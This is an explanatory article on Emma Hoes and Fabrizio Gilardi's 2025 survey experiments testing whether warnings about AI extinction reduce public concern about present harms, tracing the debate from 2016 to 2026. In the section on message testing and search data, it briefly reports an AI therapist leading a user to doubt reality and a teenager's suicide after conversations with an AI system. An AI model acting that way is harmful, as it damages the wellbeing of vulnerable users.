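# Emma Hoes's evidence on whether talk of AI extinction distracts from present harms

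## The claim that extinction warnings divert attention, up to 2023

Some researchers and company heads warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, a danger usually called existential risk. Critics answer that such warnings take attention or resources away from immediate harms, meaning damage that AI does now or could soon do, such as biased decisions, misinformation, deepfakes and job losses. This distraction claim became common in public debate about AI in 2023. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested one part of it in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in the journal *PNAS* in April 2025. They found no consistent fall in concern about immediate harms after people read about existential risk.

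The dispute is roughly between two communities of researchers and campaigners. According to Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, AI safety grew out of philosophers' worries about superintelligent machines and now works on technical problems such as keeping powerful systems under human oversight. AI ethics draws on social science and critical theory, and studies fairness, accountability and transparency in systems already in use. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties were between researchers in the same camp. But about half of the authors with two or more papers had published work touching both fields, and *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic literature review, found a large body of safety research on practical problems in current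 systems. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, treat the two camps as stereotypes that matter because people argue in their terms.

### From misplaced fears to the extinction statement

This claim predates ChatGPT. In October 2016 Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo argued in *Nature* that fears about the future of AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems that doctors, judges and lenders were already using. There was no agreed method for measuring how those systems affected people over time. Among other examples, they cited a ProPublica investigation which found that software that judges used to estimate the risk of reoffending wrongly flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. They wrote that thought experiments, especially one about a machine that rules or destroys humanity, had dominated public debate, but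 they did not accuse anyone of spreading fear on purpose. They called for more research into the social effects of AI, and more funding for it from governments, foundations and companies.

That accusation came in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reproduces the letter's call for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Bristow and colleagues count more than 30,000 signatories.

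The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Its listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, answered within days. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to tell synthetic media from real, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these and steered discussion toward imagined digital minds (quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). Gebru's organisation, the Distributed AI Research Institute, summarised the reply in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. It said that the harms follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems, and that regulators should work on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell said in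 Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's account of AI benefits the supporters of the Future of Life Institute, whose major donors include the Musk Foundation. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan objected more narrowly that the letter proposed nothing against the harms of existing tools, such as careless spreading of misinformation and the unpaid use of other people's art and writing (Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, 2023).

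A shorter and more famous statement followed on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, wrote in a single sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it (Goudarzi, 2023), including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

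### What the critics said

Hinton had begun to speak publicly about these dangers earlier that month. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, had already urged readers to turn from science fiction to today's problems. On the day of the extinction statement itself, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made a more careful version of the case in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They did not deny that a future system might go rogue. But they supposed that most signers think this would take a scientific advance nobody can yet foresee, and argued that, if so, risks people can reduce now should come first. Signers who believed that existing systems might kill everyone, they said, should shut down their data centres at once. They also argued that the industry leaders who signed were proposing regulations for future rogue systems that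 would "further cement their power". Narayanan later changed his mind about the distraction claim.

Gebru went further at the RightsCon conference in June, calling the extinction story a diversion tactic by the same people who invest heavily in AI companies, according to a summary of her remarks by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. A *Nature* editorial that month similarly argued that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand (quoted in Price, 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). The editors thought that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

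The linguist Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, research director at Gebru's institute, made the claim at length that August in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The harms they listed were wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They wrote that corporate labs put out pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", and warned the public and regulatory agencies not to fall for it. Bender still held this view in May 2026, when she told the BBC that the companies' alarms belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

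Joy Buolamwini, known for her research on bias in facial recognition, compared the dangers in *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* (2023), an extract from her book *Unmasking AI*. She pointed out that false identification of suspects and faulty pedestrian tracking in self-driving cars can already cost lives without any superintelligence. Her argument is about which danger deserves priority, and it does not depend on extinction warnings having diverted anyone's attention.

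The fullest attempt to explain why attention to extinction risk would draw attention away from present harms was *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a summer 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema* by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues. All four were AI researchers, and one was a vice president at Google. The critics differ on what they think is diverted and on whether anyone benefits.

| Critics | What the warnings divert | Do companies or backers gain? |
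|---|---|---|
| Crawford and Calo, 2016 | Researchers' attention, public debate | No such charge |
| "Stochastic Parrots" authors, March 2023 | Public debate, regulators' efforts | Yes, according to Mitchell: the institute's supporters |
| Lazar and colleagues, May 2023 | Policy priorities, public debate | Yes: the rules they propose entrench them |
| *Nature* editorial, June 2023, as in Price | Public and policy discussion | Yes: more investment, weaker case for regulation |
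| Richards and colleagues, summer 2023 | Attention of public, regulators and researchers; funding | No: most who warn are sincere |
| Hanna and Bender, August 2023 | Attention of regulators and public | Yes: corporate labs |

The charge that extinction warnings serve profit could be true without the distraction claim, and the reverse also holds. A company might use frightening forecasts to raise money while the public goes on worrying about deepfakes. Or sincere people might crowd out a topic they also care about, as Richards and colleagues think is happening. The best circumstantial evidence for a profit motive is the timing of Altman's signature. Tech Policy Press' *Artificial intelligence and the ever receding horizon of the future* notes that he signed the extinction statement shortly after suggesting that his company might leave Europe over a planned EU law on present-day matters such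 as copyright, privacy and policing. This timing is consistent with a profit motive but does not establish one.

### Three versions of the claim

Sorted by what goes astray, the critics' arguments yield three different predictions about the world, and each needs its own causal step.

One step is about public concern. People who hear about extinction would have to become less worried about immediate harms than they would otherwise have been. This would probably happen through the media. In an open letter in Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns*, Gebru and other signatories complain that technology executives and their PR departments have for too long defined how the media cover the threats.

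The version about policy agendas concerns agenda-setting, the process that decides which problems the media and governments attend to. For this version to be true, a legislature or regulator that takes up existential risk must do less about immediate harms than it would have done without the warnings. This can happen without any change in public opinion, for example if a minister changes a bill after meeting a few laboratory heads.

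The funding version of the claim is true only if money for existential risk would otherwise have gone to work on immediate harms. That is the case when a foundation or research council divides a fixed AI budget, but not when a donor would otherwise have paid for malaria nets. Bristow and colleagues list the loss of money and talent among the main grievances of people in AI ethics, and note that some people in AI safety dispute that there is an imbalance. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes how a definition alone could divert attention. If "AI safety" covers only catastrophic harm from future systems, projects on present systems become a lower priority unless they can be shown to reduce catastrophic risk too, and experts on present harms lose their place in political deliberation about safety.

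Hoes and Gilardi tested the version of the claim about public concern. A survey can show whether readers' worries shift, but not what a parliament or a foundation would have done without the warnings.

### Does finite attention settle it?

Richards and colleagues argue that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics have limited time, and funders must choose what to support. Attention is also limited, and because people take cues from one another about where to direct it, public discussion tends to concentrate on a few topics. Richards and colleagues conclude that making extinction a global priority "necessarily implies" taking attention and resources from workers' livelihoods, privacy, cybersecurity and biased decision systems. They add that work on known harms does not impair work on existential risk.

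The premises are reasonable, but the conclusion does not follow from them. If attention is finite, more attention to extinction means less for something else, which could be celebrity news rather than the immediate harms of AI. Richards and colleagues name climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration as topics that might lose attention, and none of these is an immediate harm of AI. They also grant that talk of rogue superintelligence draws policymakers and the public to AI safety. If that brings new people to the subject of AI as a whole, immediate harms could get more attention.

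The claim that extinction warnings divert attention also assumes that extinction risk and present harms compete for the same attention. This is plausible for a committee hearing that lasts an afternoon, or a newspaper with one reporter on AI. It is much less obvious over a year of news or a whole legislative programme, because the space given to AI can grow. Whether the warnings displace attention to present harms is therefore an empirical question.

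Their examples of conflicting rules are stronger. Limits on openly releasing AI models might help prevent an uncontrollable system but obstruct efforts to increase transparency and counter monopoly. Such a conflict would persist even with unlimited attention. It also shows that some measures against existential risk hinder other goals, which is a weaker result than the general asymmetry they assert. They further weaken their claim of asymmetry by conceding that some research on existential risk, such as detecting manipulative behaviour in AI systems, would bring immediate benefits.

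### Replies

The simplest reply is that people can care about both extinction risk and present harms. Brauner and Chan (2023) took this position in their *Time* article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. In VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, Alondra Nelson, a former Biden administration official, cited a policy working group that took the same view.

The philosopher Huw Price gives the fullest version of this reply, directed at the *Nature* editorial. He argues that good regulation has to deal with present and future risks together, partly because choices about a technology now can limit people's options later. He accepts that time and money are limited, but he thinks the editors overlooked a basic rule of risk management, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before one can safely ignore it. His example is the space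 shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals in cold weather. NASA's management said it aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the figure nearer one in 100. Price concludes that, with eight billion lives at stake rather than the seven aboard *Challenger*, anyone who wants to set the risk aside bears a heavy burden of proof.

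Richards and colleagues had anticipated this kind of reasoning and compared it to Pascal's wager, because if extinction is treated as infinitely bad, it outweighs everything else, however improbable it is. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The two sides therefore disagree about how likely the disaster is and how much anyone can know about that. Price makes a good case that existential risk deserves some attention, but he does not settle whether the attention it gets in practice takes attention away from immediate harms.

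In January 2025, Swoboda and colleagues restated the distraction claim as a formal argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it raises hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussion while they argue for self-regulation, allows companies to frame public discussion around the future, and turns legislators' attention toward future systems. The second is that these effects, if real, distract from present harms. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

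Swoboda and colleagues found most of the links in the distraction argument weak. Investment in generative AI had risen nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. Executives in other industries, including tobacco and energy, have long dominated policy debates, usually by playing down risks. Frightening the public would also be a risky way to avoid regulation, since frightened people tend to ask for more of it. Swoboda and colleagues cited American measures against deepfakes and bias as signs that lawmakers were still interested in present harms. They judged the claim "largely unsupported", but allowed that some distraction could occur and that extinction risks and present harms sometimes call for different priorities.

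Their analysis exposes gaps in the critics' case but does less to show that no distraction happens. Much of it consists of alternative explanations and single examples, and warnings could have caused a shift even if there is no evidence that they did. Their reconstruction of the claim also focuses entirely on companies and politicians, so it gives little separate scrutiny to the simplest mechanism, in which a reader or official thinks about one danger and forgets another. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

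Steven Byrnes, who says he is very concerned about extinction, doubts that the critics' real objection is that attention is scarce. He observes that nobody says talk of police incompetence distracts from police corruption, and that headlines about one may well bring more headlines about the other. He suspects that the two sides are competing for status. Endorsing action on existential risk means granting that its best-known advocates were right and that critics such as Gebru were wrong, which gives the advocates more authority on other subjects. If those advocates seem to care less about immediate harms, their rise looks like a setback for efforts to address those harms. This would explain why the complaint comes up between rival groups and seldom within one. But it is a guess about motives, and the critics' claim could be true even if they have a stake in it.

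The critics' own words suggest a simpler explanation. Hanna and Bender regard the idea of AI going rogue and destroying humanity as a fantasy, and anyone who believes that will think all attention to it is wasted, even if it takes none away from other problems. Richards and colleagues think extinction is very unlikely, but they want some research on it to continue and object only to making it a global priority. Evidence that people who have read about extinction still worry about biased algorithms should matter to Richards and colleagues, at least where the public's attention is concerned, but Hanna and Bender could accept that evidence without changing their objection.

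## The three survey experiments of 2024 and what they can show

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about public concern in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Their distraction hypothesis was that people who read about existential risk become less concerned about immediate harms. Each survey experiment randomly assigned respondents something to read before they answered, so if the groups' average answers differed, the reading material was the likely cause.

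### What people read and rated

All respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Study 1 began on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 people in the United States. Study 2 followed on 21 May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 on 13 June with 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples for gender and political ideology and let nobody take part twice.

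In each study, three groups read five headlines with short lead texts. One group's headlines were all about existential risks, another's were about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about the benefits of AI. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone or political slant. This helps isolate the effect of content, but sober newspaper prose may be milder than the "fearmongering" that critics complained about in 2023.

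The questions changed from study to study. In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi measured what they call capability, asking respondents how likely they thought it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, a given problem. They came to suspect that this measure mixed up how probable a problem is with how bad it would be. In Study 2 they therefore asked separately how likely the outcome was within the next ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The answers left them unsure how well people distinguished the three measures, so in Study 3 they used all of them, with capability on both the original five-point scale and a ten-point one.

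In Studies 1 and 2, each respondent rated three randomly chosen statements, one each about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 3, everyone rated all the statements, in random order. A factor analysis, which looks for questions that people tend to answer alike, separated the existential risks from the immediate ones, so respondents did not treat them as one general worry about AI.

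None of the three questions is about how worried people are. Hoes and Gilardi infer concern from the ratings, which is reasonable if people worry more about what they consider likely and serious.

### The estimates

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting the data: 18 for Study 1, 27 for Study 2 and 24 for Study 3. A p value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Even if none of the 69 effects were real, three or four p values would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance. Hoes and Gilardi therefore also give adjusted p values, which are higher to allow for the number of hypotheses. The table shows how the existential risk headlines changed average ratings. A p value of 0.00 is rounded and means less than 0.005.

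| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks, capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Existential risks, capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Immediate harms, capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Immediate harms, capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
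| Immediate harms, capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harms, likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Immediate harms, likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harms, impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| Immediate harms, impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

As intended, the headlines made people think AI more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. If the distraction hypothesis were right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time, but six of the seven estimates went up. In Study 1, the rise in AI's perceived capability to cause these harms remains significant after the adjustment. Perhaps reading about one danger of AI makes people a little warier of AI in general. The evidence for that is weaker in Study 3, where no effect on immediate harms is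 significant after the adjustment.

A small or noisy study can miss a real effect, so a high p value does not by itself show that there is none. It is more useful to ask how large a fall is compatible with the data. For the impact of immediate harms in Study 3, the estimate is 0.11 and the unadjusted p value is 0.45 (the calculations that follow are the writer's own). The estimate is therefore about 0.76 standard errors from zero, which makes one standard error about 0.145. The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors in each direction, is 0.11 ± 0.28, or roughly −0.2 to 0.4. A fall of more than a fifth of a point on the ten-point scale is therefore unlikely in that study. The same method gives about −0.1 to 0.4 for capability on the ten-point scale and −0.2 to 0.3 for likelihood. These narrow ranges are the best evidence in the article against the distraction hypothesis.

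But the headlines raised the perceived capability of AI to cause existential risks by only 0.31 points on Study 3's ten-point scale (adjusted p = 0.25). People who barely changed their minds about extinction had little reason to change their minds about deepfakes. Study 3 is good evidence that a small rise in concern about existential risk does little or nothing to reduce concern about immediate harms, but it doesn't show how that concern would change in someone who became convinced that AI will probably kill everyone.

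### Why did impact ratings fall in Study 2?

The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms in Study 2. Its adjusted p value of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold, so treating it as a clear null result would be a mistake. Adjusting p values reduces the risk of reporting effects that do not exist, but it also makes it easier to conclude that there is no effect. Hoes and Gilardi acknowledge some evidence of decreased impact and conclude that they "do not find consistent evidence" of distraction, though the title of their article omits the word "consistent".

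The gap between −0.42 and 0.11 could be due to chance. If the true effect were the same in both studies, a gap that large would turn up about one time in a hundred (again the writer's own approximate calculation). This is weaker evidence of a real difference than it sounds, because the pair was singled out for being the most discordant in the table. Nationality could also matter, because half of the people in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American. Hoes and Gilardi do not give separate results for the two countries in the article, but their data and code are in the Harvard Dataverse, so other researchers could check.

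The change in the number of statements may be a better explanation. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity may find a biased hiring tool minor by comparison. But the control group in Study 3 also rated every existential risk, so its members could make the same comparison, which could have shrunk the difference between the groups. In Study 2 the control group rated only one such statement. If this guess is right, Study 2 is closer to ordinary newspaper reading, where people don't see all the dangers listed together, and its result deserves more weight than Hoes and Gilardi give it.

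Even so, Study 2 does not clearly show distraction. Respondents who read the existential risk headlines also rated immediate harms 0.36 points more likely, although this effect is no longer significant after the adjustment. They seem to have found these harms somewhat less serious and, if anything, more likely, so it is hard to say whether their overall concern rose or fell.

### Ratings, priorities and attention

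Apart from any effect of the headlines, respondents in Study 3 rated immediate harms well above existential risks on capability and likelihood, and about the same on impact. In the University of Zurich's press release on the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that respondents are "much more worried about present risks". The ratings support this only in part. Biased decisions and misinformation were already happening in 2024, so a sensible person would rate them as more likely than a catastrophe within ten years, regardless of which worried them more. The similar scores on impact are odd, because a catastrophe for humanity would have far more impact than a biased algorithm. Many people probably interpreted the question loosely.

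A more serious problem is that distraction is about relative priority, and ratings can all rise together. If a respondent moves extinction from 4 to 6 out of 10 and leaves biased decisions at 7, concern about bias has not fallen, but its lead has shrunk from three points to one. A small shift of this kind may have happened in Study 3, where the ten-point capability ratings rose by 0.31 for existential risks and 0.14 for immediate harms. Both figures are uncertain, and immediate harms stayed ahead. Still, if people give their time or votes to whatever they rank highest, the gap between the ratings matters as well as their level.

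Psychologists have proposed that people have a finite pool of worry, so that worry about a new threat displaces worry about older ones. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, tested this with the arrival of Covid-19, using surveys, news and Twitter data from the United States, Italy and China. As attention to Covid and worry about it grew, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. A pandemic is a far greater shock than five headlines, so the comparison is loose. But if AI is similar, the critics could be right that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, and Hoes and Gilardi would still get their result.

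The three experiments could hardly detect a loss of attention. Every respondent had to rate a statement about an immediate harm, so everyone thought about that harm for a moment. To find out whether extinction stories make people think less about other topics, researchers could ask respondents to name the problems of AI without prompting, or let them choose which article to read next.

A related problem is that the control group read no headlines. In a real newspaper, an extinction story may take the place of a story about wrongful arrests, and the relevant comparison is then between people who read about existential risk and people who read about immediate harms. The design includes both groups, but Hoes and Gilardi do not report a separate estimate of the difference between them in the article.

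Hoes and Gilardi also collected more direct evidence on priorities. Respondents ranked risks by impact and, in Study 2, also by likelihood. They rated the importance of other societal issues, had the chance to support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, and in Study 2 said whether they supported AI governance and policies. The article lists these measures among its 19 outcomes but contains no results for any of them. The missing rankings matter most, because a person who moves one risk up a list has to move another down. They would be the natural way to test Hoes and Gilardi's statement that immediate harms persist "as top priorities" even among people confronted with existential threats.

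### From concern to action

A message test from October 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, gives some idea of what a forced choice looks like. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and surveyed 1,063 people in the United States. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, messages about children also did well, and messages about existential risk came last.

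So when people have to choose, extinction does not seem to beat immediate harms as a reason to act. This counts against the view that the extinction story is so gripping that nothing else can compete with it. The experiment does not test distraction, however, because no group read only about extinction before choosing. The evidence is also thin, with only three messages per theme, and a single message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real pulled down the average for mental health. The researchers, who come from organisations including the Seismic Foundation, want to mobilise the public against AI risks, including existential ones, and argue that campaigners should start from everyday harms.

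Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches, a rough measure of attention outside a survey. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023 with the extinction statement but stayed very low overall. They rose again in August 2025, when news of a Californian teenager's suicide after conversations with an AI system produced a much larger rise in searches for "AI suicide". The researchers think the two rises were connected, though they warn that search data are volatile. If they are right, interest in an immediate harm led to some interest in extinction rather than crowding it out.

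*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from late 2024 in which 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy read optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statements about AI and the economy, or none. Almost 43% said they intended to sign a petition on Change.org, but only around 3% did. Part of the gap may be due to the survey's layout, since the link came only at the end. The balanced statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 4 percentage points but lowered the share willing to sign any petition by 3.5 points. Steady ratings of immediate harms therefore do not guarantee that people remain equally ready to act on them.

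### Short exposure and missing respondents

People in the 2024 experiments read five headlines and answered questions straight afterwards, whereas the distraction claim is about months or years of coverage. The effects of a single text can also fade quickly. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, the pessimistic statement at first raised demand for political intervention by 6.7 percentage points, but a follow-up with 2,991 respondents about two months later found no remaining difference between the groups. Those statements were about jobs and the economy, and large political events, including the American presidential election, took place before the follow-up. The finding still suggests that any effect of five headlines, in either direction, would probably fade. A single session can't show whether the effects of repeated exposure add up.

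A longer exposure can shift some people's beliefs about existential risk more. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after a roughly hour-long event at Harvard. Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments before the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimated probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the share who strongly agreed that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them.

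There was no control group, the audience had chosen to come, and people who have just heard a speaker may feel some pressure to agree. The survey also included no questions about immediate harms. Still, it gives a reason to think that newcomers will shift their views further after an hour of argument than the 2024 respondents did after a few headlines. An experiment on distraction with that kind of exposure would be a much harder test of the hypothesis.

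By February 2024, many respondents had probably already seen the previous year's extinction warnings, so for them the experiments measure the effect of a little more talk about extinction. The control group read no headlines during the survey, but it had lived through the same news. If the 2023 coverage had already drawn people's concern away from immediate harms, it would have done so in every group, and comparing the groups could not reveal it.

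The samples also limit how far the results generalize. Random assignment makes the groups within a study comparable, but people who answer surveys on Prolific may not be typical of Americans or Britons, and balancing a sample by gender and ideology does not ensure a balance of age or education. This may matter little for the estimated effects, unless Prolific participants are unusually used to reading about AI. The absolute ratings are a less reliable guide to the wider public, and they date from the first half of 2024.

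None of the studies was designed to sample legislators, regulators, editors or grantmakers, whose choices matter when the claim is about policy agendas or funding. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, likewise treats the finding as evidence about individuals.

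## How the study was reported, cited and disputed, 2025 to 2026

When the article came out on 17 April 2025, Hoes and Gilardi stated flatly in its title that existential risk narratives do not distract from immediate harms. The University of Zurich headlined its press release with the finding that people are more alarmed by current risks than by apocalyptic ones, and mentioned distraction only in the text. Hoes made both points in a post on X, writing that existential risks do not distract and that people "consistently prioritize" threats such as bias and job loss over "sci-fi doom".

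The paper's title and the university's headline rest on different findings. The university's headline is based on respondents rating immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, which an ordinary survey could have found. The title is about how the headlines used in the study affected people's ratings, which took an experiment to measure.

Both findings can be true, and people can cite them for opposite purposes. Someone who wants less talk of extinction can use the comparison to argue that officials who worry about rogue superintelligence are out of step with the public, while someone who wants more can use the experiment to argue that the warnings reduce concern about bias little, if at all.

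Some claims in the publicity went beyond the data. Hoes's word "prioritize" suggests a ranking, but the article reports no results from the rankings that she and Gilardi collected. The university's photo caption said that people fear for their jobs more than for their survival, but the article gives no separate figure for job losses. Hoes was more careful in the release itself, where she said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. Her wording allows for distraction in some circumstances, which the title does not. The website Neuroscience News reprinted her remark and other parts of the release, crediting Nathalie Huber of the university.

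### How Mowshowitz and Narayanan responded

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and is himself worried about extinction, said that Hoes had checked the distraction claim and that it "simply is not true". He had expected this because he thought explaining a new danger of AI seldom makes its other dangers less frightening. He found the phrase "sci-fi doom" obnoxious but thought it made the result more believable, since any bias on Hoes's part must have run the other way. That is a fair point about the experiment, but it does not support the comparison between risks, because someone scornful of extinction fears would hope for the result it found.

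Mowshowitz's verdict is too strong. He leaves out the dip in impact ratings in Study 2, and the experiments tested only the claim about public concern. He himself concedes that attention can be limited, especially in politics.

Mowshowitz then read too much into the article's chart of average ratings in Study 3. He thought information about existential risk seemed to "clearly increase" concern about immediate harms, but the increases in Study 3 were small and not significant. The one clear rise came in Study 1, which the chart leaves out. He also thought the increase was at least as large as the one from reading about immediate harms, but Hoes and Gilardi report no estimate of the effect of reading about those harms. He believed existential risks were rated higher for impact, whereas Hoes and Gilardi describe the two kinds of risk as roughly equal. He was right, however, that people can rate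 immediate harms as more likely without being more worried about them, which is a good objection to the university's headline.

Arvind Narayanan had been on the other side in May 2023, when he wrote with Lazar and Howard. When the article appeared, he praised it and admitted that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, adding that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier and had said so in talks and on podcasts. Since the article did not change his mind, his admission is no evidence of how persuasive the experiments are. It is the judgement of an informed critic who had followed the debate since 2023, and it would still count for something if the experiments turned out to be flawed.

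Narayanan also distinguished two worries about distraction: one about individual opinions, which the article studied, and one about the coalitions of advocates who influence public policy. He thought events had not borne out the second worry either. In his view, the AI safety and AI ethics camps had often benefited from each other since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, while generally refusing to work together. That judgement has to be tested against the record of laws and campaigns.

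### The reverse effect

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post noticed that the article covers only one direction. It gives evidence that extinction warnings don't reduce concern about immediate harms, but doesn't address whether talk of immediate harms reduces concern about extinction. There is no strong reason to assume that the two effects match. Hoes and Gilardi's design could address this, because one group read only about immediate harms and then rated existential risks. The article charts that group's average ratings in Study 3 but gives no estimate of the effect, so another researcher would have to calculate it from the published data.

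The reverse effect matters because some people in AI safety claim that present-day issues distract from the risk of extinction. Another commenter recalled that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had complained of small modern issues derailing the effort to keep AI from killing everyone. This commenter suspected that Hoes and Gilardi's result holds for people who know the subject only superficially, since those deep in one camp often dismiss the other. That is plausible, but it would be hard to detect in a general sample, which would include few committed members of either camp.

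The commenter who raised the question of direction also thought that halting the development of advanced AI would relieve many present harms as well, whereas projects on present harms could draw money and talent away from preventing extinction. Richards and his colleagues had written nearly the opposite in *Noema* in 2023, that work on known harms does not impair work on existential risk. Both claims are about budgets and careers rather than public opinion.

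### A careful citation

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review of how people ascribe human traits to AI, calls it contested whether stories about the future distract from present harms. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented social, political, economic and environmental harms less visible. Against this view it cites Hoes and Gilardi. The reviewers conclude that the pair's experiments weigh against "a simple individual-level distraction hypothesis" but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

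The experiments support little more than this. The two works are also compatible, since an agenda can hide a harm from officials while the public still worries about it. The reviewers report that concern about current harms did not fall but omit the dip in Study 2, which makes the result look tidier than it is. They also suggest that describing AI in human terms makes hypothetical machine minds vivid and so may contribute to misplaced fears and distraction, but they say this needs further research.

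### The distraction claim in autumn 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives", and that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a researcher still at Anthropic, agreed and put the probability of this happening within ten years above 10%. Hubinger's post alone drew 37 million views. Critics soon revived the distraction claim, though they did not all mean the same thing by it.

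The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, wrote that a constant focus on the end of the world had made AI's real harms worse. He thinks that a decade of "Doomer" talk has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because venture capitalists invest billions more each time someone warns that AI will kill us all. Unlike Gebru in 2023, he does not call this talk a ruse, and he accepts that at least some companies really believe the warnings. His explanation has little to do with what the public worries about, and Hoes and Gilardi measured neither investment nor corporate power, so their result does not test his argument. The argument is weakest in its claim that the warnings drive investment. Swoboda and colleagues had already objected that the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the alarm, and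 Marcus would need to show that investors would have paid less for the same products without the warnings.

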